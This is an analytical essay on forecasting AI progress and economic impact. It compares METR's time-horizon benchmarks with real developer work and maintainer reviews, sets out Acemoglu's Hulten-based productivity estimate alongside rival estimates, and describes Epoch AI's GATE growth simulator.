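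Later that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's new capability results. The update adds tasks that take people much longer than those in the old suite, and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but AI remains weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. Forecasters who join the new measurements to the old series will face the same problem as with Time Horizon 1.1, because a change in the slope could come from the new tasks or from the AIs.

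## Comparing benchmark time horizons with real work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions, and a program checks the answer. At work, people often have to find out what a client wants, remember why a colleague wrote something odd two years ago, and persuade others to accept a change. AI could follow METR's trend exactly and still improve more slowly at the work that forecasters care about.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper in which METR published the trend, describes how its tasks can differ from real work. The tasks never involve cooperating or competing with other agents, they rarely penalize a single mistake, and most take place in settings that change only when the AI changes them.

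### What a horizon measures

A twelve-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take a person twelve hours, so an AI with that horizon can't necessarily work alone for twelve hours. According to METR, an AI is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes. The task also has to be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

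The essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”* (2025) questions whether human time is a sensible unit of difficulty. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to get through the Northwest Passage, but it would be odd to call Amundsen's feat three-fifths as hard as Shannon's. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) makes the related point that AI can quickly do some things that take people extremely long, so human time can't explain every improvement in AI.

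The critic also objects to the choice of problems, and compares METR's extrapolation to forecasting the moon landing from Stone Age canoe trips. Nobody can write an automatic test without knowing what a solution looks like, and many important problems are hard because nobody knows that yet. Companies can also train AI on anything with an automatic test, so AI is probably best at the kind of task that benchmarks contain.

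One commenter replied that the trend needs no theory behind it because it is an empirical regularity, like the scaling laws that relate an AI's training to its performance. This answers the complaint about units well, since a crude measure can still predict well, as the critic accepts. The reply is weaker against the complaint about problems, because a regularity found on one kind of task may not hold for another.

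Another commenter pointed out that AI 2027 uses the trend only for machine learning engineering. Even that may be too broad, depending on how much of AI research is routine. Setting up and running an experiment looks much like METR's tasks, but inventing the transformer, one of the critic's examples, does not.

### What Kwa concedes and what he defends

Kwa, a main author on METR's paper, responded to the criticism and some misreadings in a January 2026 note for METR. He doesn't retract the paper's results, but he rejects several of the ways people had used them.

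He concedes that the measurements are imprecise, and says he has no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He also says a company can't hand an AI every task shorter than its horizon, because some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation either. The AI may need help half as often, but its remaining failures will probably take people longer to sort out.

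He thinks the meaning of very long horizons is unclear. None of METR's tasks involve interacting with a person, so a three-year horizon could mean that an AI can do a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback, or with none.

Kwa still defends the horizon as an intuitive way to compare AI with people and thinks the paper measured the rate of progress on software and research tasks well. The numbers he cares about most are a doubling time of six to seven months and, if that pace continues, a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in 2030. Recent growth has been faster. If the horizon doubles every four months from the twelve hours that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it will reach one working month in about May 2027.

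### Developers with and without AI

METR has also measured real work, in a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers listed tasks from their own projects in advance, and METR randomly allowed or banned AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, and many of the tasks were about that long, so the slowdown was surprising.

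METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who between them worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that AI now cut the original developers' time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new developers the cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. (A 4% cut makes work about 1.04 times as fast, which is probably where Kokotajlo's lower bound for uplift came from.)

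METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to accept working without AI. Some participants worked on something else while the AI was running, so they couldn't easily say how long a task had taken.

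The re-analysis *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The difference supports METR's explanation, because leaving out such tasks would lower the average. But nobody can estimate the gain on tasks that developers never submitted.

In its progress report, METR said its new data suggested that recent AI speeds developers up materially. That is plausible, but the size of the effect is largely unknown. The trials also can't provide a growth rate to compare with the horizon trend, since the two intervals for the original developers overlap.

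Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026) inferred that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. His calculation assumes that code is still as good and as concise as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with his modelling assumptions and conclusion.

### Code that passes the tests but isn't usable

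To find out why AI had slowed developers down, METR (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two of the projects in the first trial. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. Claude's code passed the maintainers' own tests 38% of the time, about what its one-hour time horizon would predict, so by that measure the real tasks were no harder than those in METR's benchmark.

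METR then reviewed 15 of the AI's pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, and judged that none could go into the project unchanged. Even the four that passed the tests did not include adequate tests of their own, and most had poor documentation or formatting. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of these four and 42 minutes to fix a typical one of the 15.

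These repair times don't fully explain the slowdown. Forty-two minutes is a little over half of 1.3 hours, so if the estimates were right, developers who started from the AI's code should have saved time. METR called the estimates very rough, and the original developers didn't make them. Developers also spend time writing instructions and waiting for the AI.

A larger study used SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of real issues from open-source projects. METR (2026) asked four maintainers to review 296 pull requests by five AIs without telling them who had written the code. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that their projects had already accepted, and would have merged only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the AIs' approval rates by 0.68, so an AI with 34% approval scored 50%. The adjusted scores were still about 24 percentage points lower than the AIs' scores on the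 automatic tests.

The next table gives METR's estimates of the 50% horizon under each kind of scoring. The ratios are calculated from the rounded minutes.

| AI | Automatic tests, minutes | Maintainers' review, minutes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 | 4 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 2 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 8 | 6 |

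The first and last rows suggest that the gap tripled in the 15 months between those two releases. But the ratio doesn't rise steadily, and it is largest for GPT-5, whose code the maintainers found much worse than that of Anthropic's models. METR considers it well established that a large gap exists, but very uncertain whether it is growing. Scores under review rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores under automatic tests, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the AIs that led the field at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

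METR doesn't conclude that AI can't write acceptable code. Each AI had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a change after review. Better instructions might fix many of the faults. The newest AI in the study dates from September 2025.

### Other kinds of work

Kwa's note also reports a METR follow-up that applied the same method outside software. Horizons for maths were similar to those for software, but horizons for computer tasks that depend on vision were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because AI was bad at seeing what was on the screen. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes.

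Epoch AI gives an example from OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks. People scored about 73% in a median time of under two minutes, while the best AI at the time scored a little over 40%. Yet AI could already quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

METR also found exponential growth in the other domains, which counts against the suspicion that such growth is limited to software, though one participant in the discussion of the critic's essay noted that the rate differed between domains. The time a task takes humans may also not predict whether an AI succeeds at it. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and the AI's success rate. Kwa expected price to be a decent stand-in for hours of work and says he still doesn't know why it isn't.

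### Whose time METR measured

A horizon also depends on the people METR timed. They had about five years' relevant experience on average, and most had attended leading universities. METR paid them bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others, which gave them a reason to guess or give up early on a hard task and move to one where they could earn more.

METR times tasks using only successful human attempts, so a task that many people fail can seem shorter than it is, which makes AI look worse. When METR calculated a time horizon for the people, it got about an hour and a half, although it had paid them for up to eight hours per task. It attributes much of this low figure to the payment scheme. The choice of average matters less, since Kwa estimates that using the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would lengthen the average times by about 25%.

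In a discussion on Transformer, a critic predicted that people paid differently would have finished the tasks faster, and argued that METR's graph should not change anyone's views at all. If people could do every task in half the time, every horizon would halve, but the doubling time would stay the same. The graph loses much of its value only if the error depends on task length. If METR's times were right for the shortest tasks and ten times too long for the longest, with the error growing evenly in between, the tasks would span a factor of 1,000 instead of 10,000. A seven-month doubling time would become about nine months, which is a sizeable error but leaves much of the trend in place. Estimates of recent growth are more vulnerable to this kind of error because most of the longer tasks have no measured human times.

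Familiarity with the code has a much larger effect. When METR gave contractors a few issues from one of its own software projects, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. One issue required short comments in ten files. A maintainer finished it in five minutes and a contractor in 93, and the AIs failed in about 30 attempts. The AIs' success rates fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. If that holds generally, a twelve-hour horizon corresponds to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of a maintainer's work. This range is rough because it comes from a handful of issues.

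The trend's slope can also depend on whose task times are used. METR's own tasks gave a doubling time of 143 days for AIs released in 2024, while SWE-bench Verified gave about 70 days. SWE-bench Verified's task lengths were estimates for an engineer who had already spent a few hours learning the code. METR found that its contractors took longer than these estimates, especially on the easiest tasks. The low estimates made the weaker AIs' horizons look too short and later progress look too fast.

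### A constant gap and a growing one

METR's main defence is that a constant gap between benchmark and real-work horizons changes the level of the trend but not its growth rate. Its paper gives an example that starts from OpenAI's o1, with a horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days. A one-month horizon is then eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away. Halving the starting horizon delays that date by only 0.6 years, while making the doubling time twice as long delays it by 4.8 years.

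If time horizons double every four months, which is close to recent estimates, even a tenfold gap between benchmark and real work delays a forecast by only about 13 months, because a factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings. The sixfold gap for Claude Sonnet 4.5 adds 10 to 11 months, and the gap between contractors and maintainers adds 9 to 17. Multiplying the two gaps would give a factor of 30 to 108, or 20 to 27 months, but this probably counts part of the same problem twice. Maintainers may reject code because it breaks a project's conventions, which a newcomer also has to learn.

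The calculation assumes that every doubling takes the same time. But Nguyen and Fithian found that equal multiples of human time do not represent equal increases in difficulty for AI, so a tenfold gap could take more or less than 13 months to close, depending on the task lengths involved. More importantly, the calculation assumes that the gap stays constant. The next table starts from a benchmark horizon of 12 hours that doubles every four months, and a real-work horizon a tenth as long.

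| Real-work horizon doubles every | Gap after one year | Time until it reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 10-fold | 28 months |
| 6 months | 20-fold | 43 months |
| 8 months | 28-fold | 57 months |

The best evidence for a constant gap is METR's messiness analysis. METR scored its longer tasks on 16 features of difficult real work, such as novelty, limited resources and a changing environment. AI did worse on the messier tasks than on the less messy ones but improved at a similar rate on both. This is encouraging for forecasters, but as the critic's supporters pointed out, even the messier tasks weren't very messy.

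There is also reason to expect the gap to grow. Kwa notes that companies train AI extensively on tasks that a program can grade, so a benchmark of such tasks exaggerates real ability unless it is more realistic than the companies' own training tasks. But METR suggested in 2025 that the gap might close if AI could grade documentation and code quality well enough for companies to train on those too.

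If maintainers reviewed work by several generations of AI on the same issues and the ratio between the two horizons kept rising, that would be the clearest evidence of a growing gap. The issues would need to vary widely in how long they take to fix, because METR had to extrapolate beyond most of its SWE-bench data to estimate horizons. Slower progress on much messier tasks, or on tasks that require long familiarity with a project, would also be evidence.

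METR is considering repeated trials with fixed tasks, which would stop developers from withholding the work that AI helps with most. If the time AI saved stayed the same from trial to trial while horizons kept doubling, the benchmark would be becoming a less reliable guide to real work. But such trials wouldn't directly measure the gap between benchmark performance and real work, since nobody knows how much more time AI should save as its horizon grows.

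Reviews could take years to reveal moderate growth in the gap between benchmark and real-work horizons. If benchmark horizons double every four months and real-work horizons every six, the ratio between them doubles every year. It would take more than three years to grow tenfold, and the ratios for the AIs in METR's study already differ by that much.

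## Replacing the inputs of Acemoglu's estimate of a small economic effect

An AI that could do all of a programmer's work but nothing else would raise national output only modestly, because programming is a small part of the economy. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) applied this reasoning to every kind of work. It responded to forecasts such as Goldman Sachs's, which was that AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth for ten years. Acemoglu's estimate was less than a tenth of that.

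### A theorem and four inputs

Acemoglu's estimate relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, a result from 1978:

rise in total factor productivity = share of GDP from affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks

Suppose an economy spends $100 on production, and $4.60 of that pays for tasks that AI makes cheaper. If AI cuts the cost of those tasks by 14.4%, the same output costs about 66 cents less, so productivity rises by about 0.66%. Hulten's theorem lets economists calculate this without knowing how the tasks fit together, as long as the change is small and firms were already using their resources efficiently.

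The figures in this example are Acemoglu's, and he got the $4.60 from two studies. Eloundou and colleagues rated which work tasks AI could help with. Acemoglu used their ratings, weighted occupations by their share of American wages, and found that 20% of labour tasks were exposed to AI. Svanberg and colleagues studied computer vision and estimated that firms could profitably use AI for 23% of exposed tasks. Multiplying the two percentages gives 4.6%.

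The saving also came from two studies. ChatGPT had made professionals about 40% more productive at writing tasks, and an AI assistant had made customer service workers 14% more productive. Acemoglu took the average, 27%, as the saving on labour. Since labour accounts for only a little over half of costs in the industries concerned, the overall saving is 14.4%. The whole calculation is:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.53 = 0.0066

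The figure in the April 2024 draft was 0.71%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). A labour share of 0.57 instead of 0.53 would explain the difference between the two versions, and later critics took 0.57 from the draft. Both figures are about 0.7%.

Acemoglu considers 0.66% an upper limit, because both studies measured tasks that are easy for AI to learn. In what he calls hard-to-learn tasks, the right decision depends on context and there is no objective measure of success, so an AI has to learn mostly from how people behave. He estimates that at most 73% of exposed tasks are easy and that AI saves a quarter as much on the hard ones. The average saving is then about 80% of the original (0.73 + 0.27 × 0.25), which lowers the gain to 0.53%. He calls these assumptions speculative, but METR has since found a similar pattern in programming,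 where AI often writes code that maintainers would reject even though it passes automatic tests.

### The same formula with a tenfold result

*AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) uses Acemoglu's formula and estimates a productivity gain of 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times his. It triples the exposed share to 60%, roughly doubles the profitable share to 50%, and raises the labour saving to 40%. The larger exposed share accounts for nearly half of the difference between the two estimates on a logarithmic scale.

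Aghion and Bunel's weakest change is the 60% exposure figure, which comes from a study that rated the abilities jobs require instead of the tasks they consist of. A study that rated tasks found 18.5%, close to Acemoglu's figure. A broader definition of exposure probably includes a lot of work that AI helps with only slightly, yet Aghion and Bunel apply a 40% saving to all of it.

Their objection to the 23% is much stronger. That figure describes computer vision at the costs of the time, while Acemoglu was forecasting ten years of AI in general. Svanberg and colleagues had themselves projected that if costs fell by 22% a year, about as fast as computing had been getting cheaper, AI would become profitable for about half of exposed tasks within ten years. If costs halved every year, the share would reach about 80%.

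Acemoglu had considered cheaper chips and reported that the ten-year gain would still be only about 0.9%. With his other inputs unchanged, that implies a profitable share of about 31%. A 50% share would raise the gain to about 1.4%. So he probably underestimated how much falling costs matter, but correcting this input alone leaves his forecast far below Goldman Sachs's.

The difference over labour savings is smaller. Aghion and Bunel included a study in which programmers became 56% more productive. Acemoglu had left it out of his main estimate because he thought it was less likely to apply broadly. Aghion and Bunel also noted that the gain in customer service rose from 14% in the first month to about 25% later. They call 0.68 points a year their "median estimate", but it comes from a single set of preferred inputs. Using the lowest value for every input gives 0.07 points a year, and using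 the highest gives 1.24.

*Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) summarizes how economists at the OECD made the calculation sector by sector. They estimated each sector's gain, then put the gains into a model of how sectors buy from one another. The second step can reduce the total. If AI makes software much cheaper but does little for haircuts, spending can shift towards haircuts, and fast-improving sectors then make up less of the economy.

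The main estimates in the original working paper, *Miracle or Myth?*, were that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth. The abstract of a later version, quoted on a Japanese economics blog (himaginary, 2025, *奇跡か伝説か?*), gives 0.3 to 0.9 points.

The estimate also depends on the country. In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) estimated labour productivity gains of 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year for highly exposed countries such as the United States and Britain. Gains were up to 50% smaller in several other countries, which have smaller finance and information technology sectors and were expected to adopt AI more slowly. According to their policy brief on this work, they varied the speed of adoption across three scenarios, so part of the range reflects uncertainty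 about how quickly firms will adopt AI.

### Savings estimated from conversations with Claude

The inputs so far came from experiments and expert ratings. Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains* (November 2025) instead used 100,000 conversations with Claude, the company's AI model. Claude estimated how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took with AI. By these estimates, the tasks would have taken 1.4 hours on average, and AI reduced that time by about 80%.

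Anthropic then weighted each kind of task by its share of working time and wages, and counted no gain for tasks that didn't appear in the sample. If everyone adopted the AI of 2025 within ten years, labour productivity would rise by 1.8% a year and total factor productivity by about 1.1%.

Labour productivity would rise by about 18% over the decade. If AI saved 80% on every affected task, those tasks would make up about 11% of the wage bill, compared with Acemoglu's 4.6%. The size of the saving therefore explains more of the gap between the two estimates than the number of tasks does.

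There are good reasons to doubt the 80% figure. Anthropic didn't count the time people spent outside the conversation checking or correcting Claude's work. It notes that randomized trials, which measure finished tasks, have found savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and in some cases a loss. On software tasks, Claude's estimates of how long people take without AI correlated with actual times almost as well as developers' own estimates did, but this didn't test the estimated saving. People also choose which tasks to bring to Claude. A lawyer who uses it for simple contracts may save 80% of the time on those and much less on the rest, but Anthropic's method applies the 80% to all contracts.

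The theorem is exact only for small changes, so it is also less accurate for savings this large. Suppose a task accounts for 20% of costs and becomes five times as fast. If firms want the same amount of it as before, costs fall by 16% and productivity rises by 19%. If they use so much more of it that it still accounts for 20% of costs, productivity rises by 38%. Anthropic took the logarithm of each speed-up, which is equivalent to the second assumption. For gains of 27%, the two assumptions give nearly the same result.

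In January 2026 Anthropic lowered its estimate of AI's effect on labour productivity growth to allow for tasks that Claude fails. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports a new range of 1.0 to 1.2 percentage points a year. When software sent Claude requests directly, it succeeded on about 60% of tasks shorter than an hour and 45% of those longer than five hours. In ordinary conversations the success rate fell much more slowly as tasks got longer, probably because people can correct Claude as they go. Those corrections take time, which offsets some of the gain from the higher success rate.

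*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) gives a much higher estimate of about 20% productivity growth from language models over ten years. It draws on experiments that measured how much more productive people became at consulting, data analysis and management tasks when they used larger models. The paper extended this trend to get an average gain of 175% for the decade, which it used in place of Acemoglu's 27%.

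If only the cost saving is changed to 175%, Acemoglu's formula gives a gain of 4.6%, not 20%, with 20% of tasks exposed and a labour share of 0.57. The result reaches 20% only if AI is profitable for essentially every exposed task. The 175% figure is also a productivity gain, and a cost saving can't exceed 100%. A person who produces 2.75 times as much per hour spends 64% less time on each unit of output. With a 64% saving, the gain over the decade is about 7% to 12% even if AI is profitable for every exposed task, depending on whether firms use more of the tasks that become cheaper.

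An earlier paper with the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), used the method with data on translation alone. Its estimate therefore depended on larger models improving other work in the same proportion, although translation is among the occupations most exposed to AI. The newer experiments cover more kinds of work, but the extrapolation still depends on the trend holding steady for years.

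The next table puts the estimates on the same yearly basis. The entries for the G7 study and Anthropic's revision are converted from labour productivity, using the ratio of about 0.6 from Anthropic's first estimate. The 11% for Anthropic and the 100% in the last row are implied by the results.

| Estimate | Tasks exposed | Share of those that AI takes on | Saving on labour | Total factor productivity, points a year |
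|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, main estimate | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.07 |
| Acemoglu, allowing for hard tasks | 20% | 23% | about 22% | 0.05 |
| Aghion and Bunel, lowest inputs | 18.5% | 23% | 27% | 0.07 |
| Aghion and Bunel, preferred inputs | 60% | 50% | 40% | 0.68 |
| Aghion and Bunel, highest inputs | 68% | 80% | 40% | 1.24 |
| OECD team, 2024 | by sector | by scenario | from earlier studies | 0.25–0.6 |
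| OECD team, United States and Britain, 2025 | by sector | by scenario | from earlier studies | about 0.2–0.8 |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | about 11% | 100% | 80% | 1.1 |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | about 11% | 100% | 80%, less failures | about 0.6–0.7 |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, 2025 | 20% | about 100% | 175% productivity gain | 2.0 |

Several of the estimates lie between 0.2 and 0.9, but this is not strong evidence for that range because they all use Acemoglu's formula and rely on some of the same studies of AI's effect on work.

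### What the formula leaves out

Acemoglu lists four ways AI can raise productivity. It can take over tasks from people, help people with tasks they still do, improve tasks that machines already do, and create new tasks. He includes only the first two in his main estimate. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that his paper's chief fault is dismissing the other two without good arguments or evidence.

The third, which economists call deepening automation, could be large. The critic's examples are an algorithm that gives better search results on the same computers, and cheap cameras with machine learning that replace expensive quality-control equipment. Acemoglu's defence is that generative AI affects different tasks from those that robots and earlier software took over, and he cites a negative correlation between the two kinds of exposure. The correlation is evidence about robots and routine manual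 work, but it is less convincing for software, and his own example of deepening is an already automated computer security task that generative AI does better.

Jones and Tonetti give a more general reason to count the gains that come after a task is automated. If firms switch to a machine as soon as it costs the same as a worker, the switch itself brings no gain. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people do. They estimate that the difference has been at least 3 percentage points a year. In Acemoglu's main estimate, AI takes on labour worth about 2.4% of output. If AI outpaced workers by the same margin, these later improvements would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to growth, as much as his whole estimate. That is still small, but it wouldn't end after ten years, and it would grow as AI took on more work.

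Acemoglu agrees that new tasks could raise productivity considerably more than his estimate suggests, but he quantifies only harmful ones, such as online manipulation. From a study of social media he takes revenue of $53 per user each month and a welfare loss equivalent to $19. If such activities added 2% to GDP, welfare would fall by 2% × 19/53, or about 0.72%. This is a useful warning about GDP as a measure, but it doesn't justify leaving out the benefits of useful new tasks. In MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, he says nobody knows yet where the new tasks for people will come from, which is a reason for uncertainty more than for an upper limit.

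Acemoglu also leaves out the effect of AI on science. He mentions its successes with proteins and crystal structures but thinks large-scale advances of this kind are unlikely within ten years. Aghion and Bunel leave research out too, but they say their estimate may therefore be a lower bound, because automating existing work raises productivity once, whereas faster discovery could raise its growth rate permanently. They add that millions of candidate materials are of little use until someone has tested them, and that a few dominant technology companies could hold growth back. The need for laboratory testing makes Acemoglu's ten-year limit more reasonable for materials than for software, where an AI can test its ideas on a computer.

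Acemoglu allows for extra investment but reports its effect separately. If the capital stock rises in proportion to productivity, GDP gains 0.93% to 1.16% over the decade. If firms invest as much as they did in response to earlier automation, the upper limit is about 1.4% to 1.56%. He doesn't count the extra GDP from this investment as an additional benefit because people have to give up consumption to pay for it.

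Jonathan Haskel of Imperial College London gives investment a much larger role than Acemoglu does. He counts investment in software, data and other intangible assets and projects its recent growth forward. The announcement of his talk, MS2Discovery's *Distinguished visiting speaker AI as an innovation*, puts the gain in labour productivity at as much as 1 percentage point a year for the United States and about 0.3 for Europe. His method includes spending that a list of tasks leaves out, but the estimate holds only if the new investment is about as productive as the old.

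Aghion and Bunel also made an estimate without the formula, by comparing AI with earlier technologies. Labour productivity growth in Europe rose by 1.3 percentage points when factories adopted electricity in the 1920s, and growth in the United States rose by 0.8 points during the computer boom that began in the mid-1990s. A similar rise from AI would exceed nearly every estimate in the table. But the comparison assumes that AI belongs with the most productive inventions of the past, which Acemoglu disputes, and both earlier rises faded within about a dozen years.

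Acemoglu's framework can't represent a much larger change, in which AI can do almost all work and its output pays for more AI. He mentions forecasts of this kind, including one in which GDP doubles in ten years, but his method can't test them. Simulators such as GATE are designed to do that.

### From saved time to finished output

The formula assumes that a saving on a task raises output in proportion to the task's cost. Software is a good place to test this assumption because both the work and the product leave public records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%.

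The formula may predict this difference. Claude estimated for Anthropic that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code. If that part of the job becomes 2.8 times as productive and nothing else changes, output should rise by about 27% (2.8^0.23 ≈ 1.27). The close match is partly luck, since coding activity isn't the same as productivity and 180% is the top of a range. But the result is stronger evidence against applying a coding gain to a programmer's whole job than against Acemoglu's method, which weights each gain by cost. More releases also don't necessarily add economic value, because some may go unused.

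Studies of workers and firms have mixed results. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) reviews them and cites Danish administrative data in which adopting chatbots had only small effects on earnings and hours. Workers may still have become more productive, since they could finish more in the same hours without being paid more, or take breaks in the time they save. Other studies in the review found that German firms using AI were more productive, and that firms which hired people with AI skills grew faster, mainly by developing new products. Those gains went mostly to larger firms. Product development is one of the channels that Acemoglu's main estimate omits. However, AI may not have caused these differences between firms, because firms that were already doing well may have been quicker to invest in it.

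It is too early to tell from national statistics which forecast is right. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimate that American labour productivity ran about 1.9 points above its 2015–2019 trend in the two and a half years after ChatGPT's release. If AI had caused all of this, its effect would already exceed what Acemoglu expects over ten years. But the period includes the recovery from the pandemic, and the result depends on the choice of trend. By Anthropic's figures, productivity growth has averaged 1.8% a year since 2019, below the average of 2.1% since 1947. The effect Acemoglu predicts, about 0.1 points a year, would be almost impossible to detect in such data.

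### The inputs that have aged worst

Acemoglu slightly lowered his estimate between the draft and the version published in *Economic Policy* in 2025, although the changes critics asked for would all have raised it.

The 23% is now the hardest of Acemoglu's inputs to defend. It was doubtful even in 2024, because it came from one kind of AI at one level of cost, and people have since used language models for a broad range of work. According to Anthropic's *Economic Research*, the share of jobs in which people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks rose from 36% in January 2025 data to 49% a year later. The later figure pools all of Anthropic's reports, so it could only go up, and somebody's use of Claude for a task doesn't show that a firm would profit from using it throughout. Still, such broad use is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI will be worthwhile for less than a twentieth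 of all labour tasks by 2034.

The 27% saving is also out of date, because it comes from two studies published in 2023 of AI tools much weaker than today's. Its replacement is less clear. METR's trials of experienced developers found a slowdown in early 2025 and a modest, unreliable speed-up later that year. Claude's own estimate of 80% is too generous for the reasons above. Acemoglu's distinction between easy and hard tasks has held up better than either input, though his guess that AI saves a quarter as much on hard tasks is still not based on any measurement.

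The exposed share matters most for anyone who expects a large effect. Even if AI did every exposed task for free and firms used it wherever they could, Acemoglu's formula would give a gain of only 10.6% over the decade, or about 1 percentage point a year, with 20% of tasks exposed and a labour share of 0.53. A forecast well above that requires many more exposed tasks or a different model. Eloundou and colleagues produced their exposure ratings with help from GPT-4, which METR later found to have a time horizon of minutes. The ratings anticipated some improvement, but by early 2026 the best AI systems had horizons of about half a day.

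## Economic theory and observed spending as tests of Epoch AI's GATE simulator

In Epoch AI's GATE, the share of tasks that AI can do grows with available compute until AI can do every task, whereas in Acemoglu's formula the economist chooses that share. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes a loop in which investment buys compute, compute automates tasks, automation raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more compute. The model also calculates how much the world should already be spending on AI, which readers can compare with companies' actual spending.

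### From compute to output

The modellers took the compute needed for full automation, 10^36.5 FLOP, from Cotra's report. AI starts out doing about 10% of tasks. From roughly 10^30.5 FLOP, each tenfold increase in compute automates another 15% of tasks. As in Davidson's model, longer thinking can make up for a smaller training run. With the default settings, 100,000 times as much thinking is equivalent to a training run about 300 times as large, so full automation takes a run of about 10^34 effective FLOP. The largest run in the model at the start of 2025 is 5 × 10^25.

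Under GATE's default settings, better algorithms can supply at most a 10,000-fold gain, so the physical compute in the largest run has to grow at least 20,000-fold. According to Epoch AI's documentation, algorithms initially improve by 70% a year. One study of language models found that efficiency doubled every eight months, or grew about 180% a year, but the modellers expected slower progress towards AI that can do everything. Cotra had assumed a slower rate for much the same reason, and her figure turned out to be far too low.

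Running the AI takes compute too. In the model, matching one human worker for a year takes 10^15 FLOP on the easiest task and 10^24 on the hardest. The modellers assume that 10^28 FLOP a year was available in 2025, which could run ten trillion AI workers on the easiest task but only 10,000 on the hardest. The world would therefore need many more chips even if somebody had already trained an AI that could do every job.

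Two formulas then give output:

output = labour^0.65 × capital^0.35

labour = (average of n^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.65

Here n is the number of workers on a task, human or AI. Because ρ is negative, tasks with few workers limit the total, however many workers the other tasks have. The table shows the highest output these formulas allow if AI labour on the automated tasks is unlimited and capital stays the same. Output before automation is 1.

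| Share of tasks automated | Displaced workers stay idle | Displaced workers move to other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 70% | 3.3 | 7.3 |
| 90% | 10 | 45 |

By default, GATE uses the second assumption, and workers move at once.

### Investment with foresight

GATE replaces the fixed investment rule of Davidson's takeoff model with a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who chooses the spending path that gives an average household the most benefit from consumption over all future years. By default, the planner knows how much compute each task will need and that AI will eventually do every task, so heavy investment makes sense long before AI earns much.

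The resulting sums are enormous. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the planner's best investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion, nearly a quarter of world output. Their explanation starts from the roughly $50 trillion that the world pays its workers each year. As a simplified example, suppose full automation is ten years away and would let AI produce $50 trillion a year. Getting there a year sooner is then worth about $31 trillion today at a 5% discount rate, so spending $25 trillion to do it would pay off. (The example ignores the fact that richer people value an extra dollar less, which GATE includes, and any output beyond what workers produce now.)

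In GATE, adding compute quickly is expensive. With the default settings, installing as much compute in one year as already exists costs ten times what the same machines would cost without the rush. Spending the whole $25 trillion on hardware would buy only about four times as much new compute in the first year as the $200 billion that the modellers took as actual spending, because most of the extra money would go on the higher cost of installing it quickly.

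In GATE's default run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. Growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, and it exceeds 30% somewhere between 50% and 70% automation. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that launched the model, gives a range for growth of 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year. It also reports that even under conservative settings, the world has enough compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

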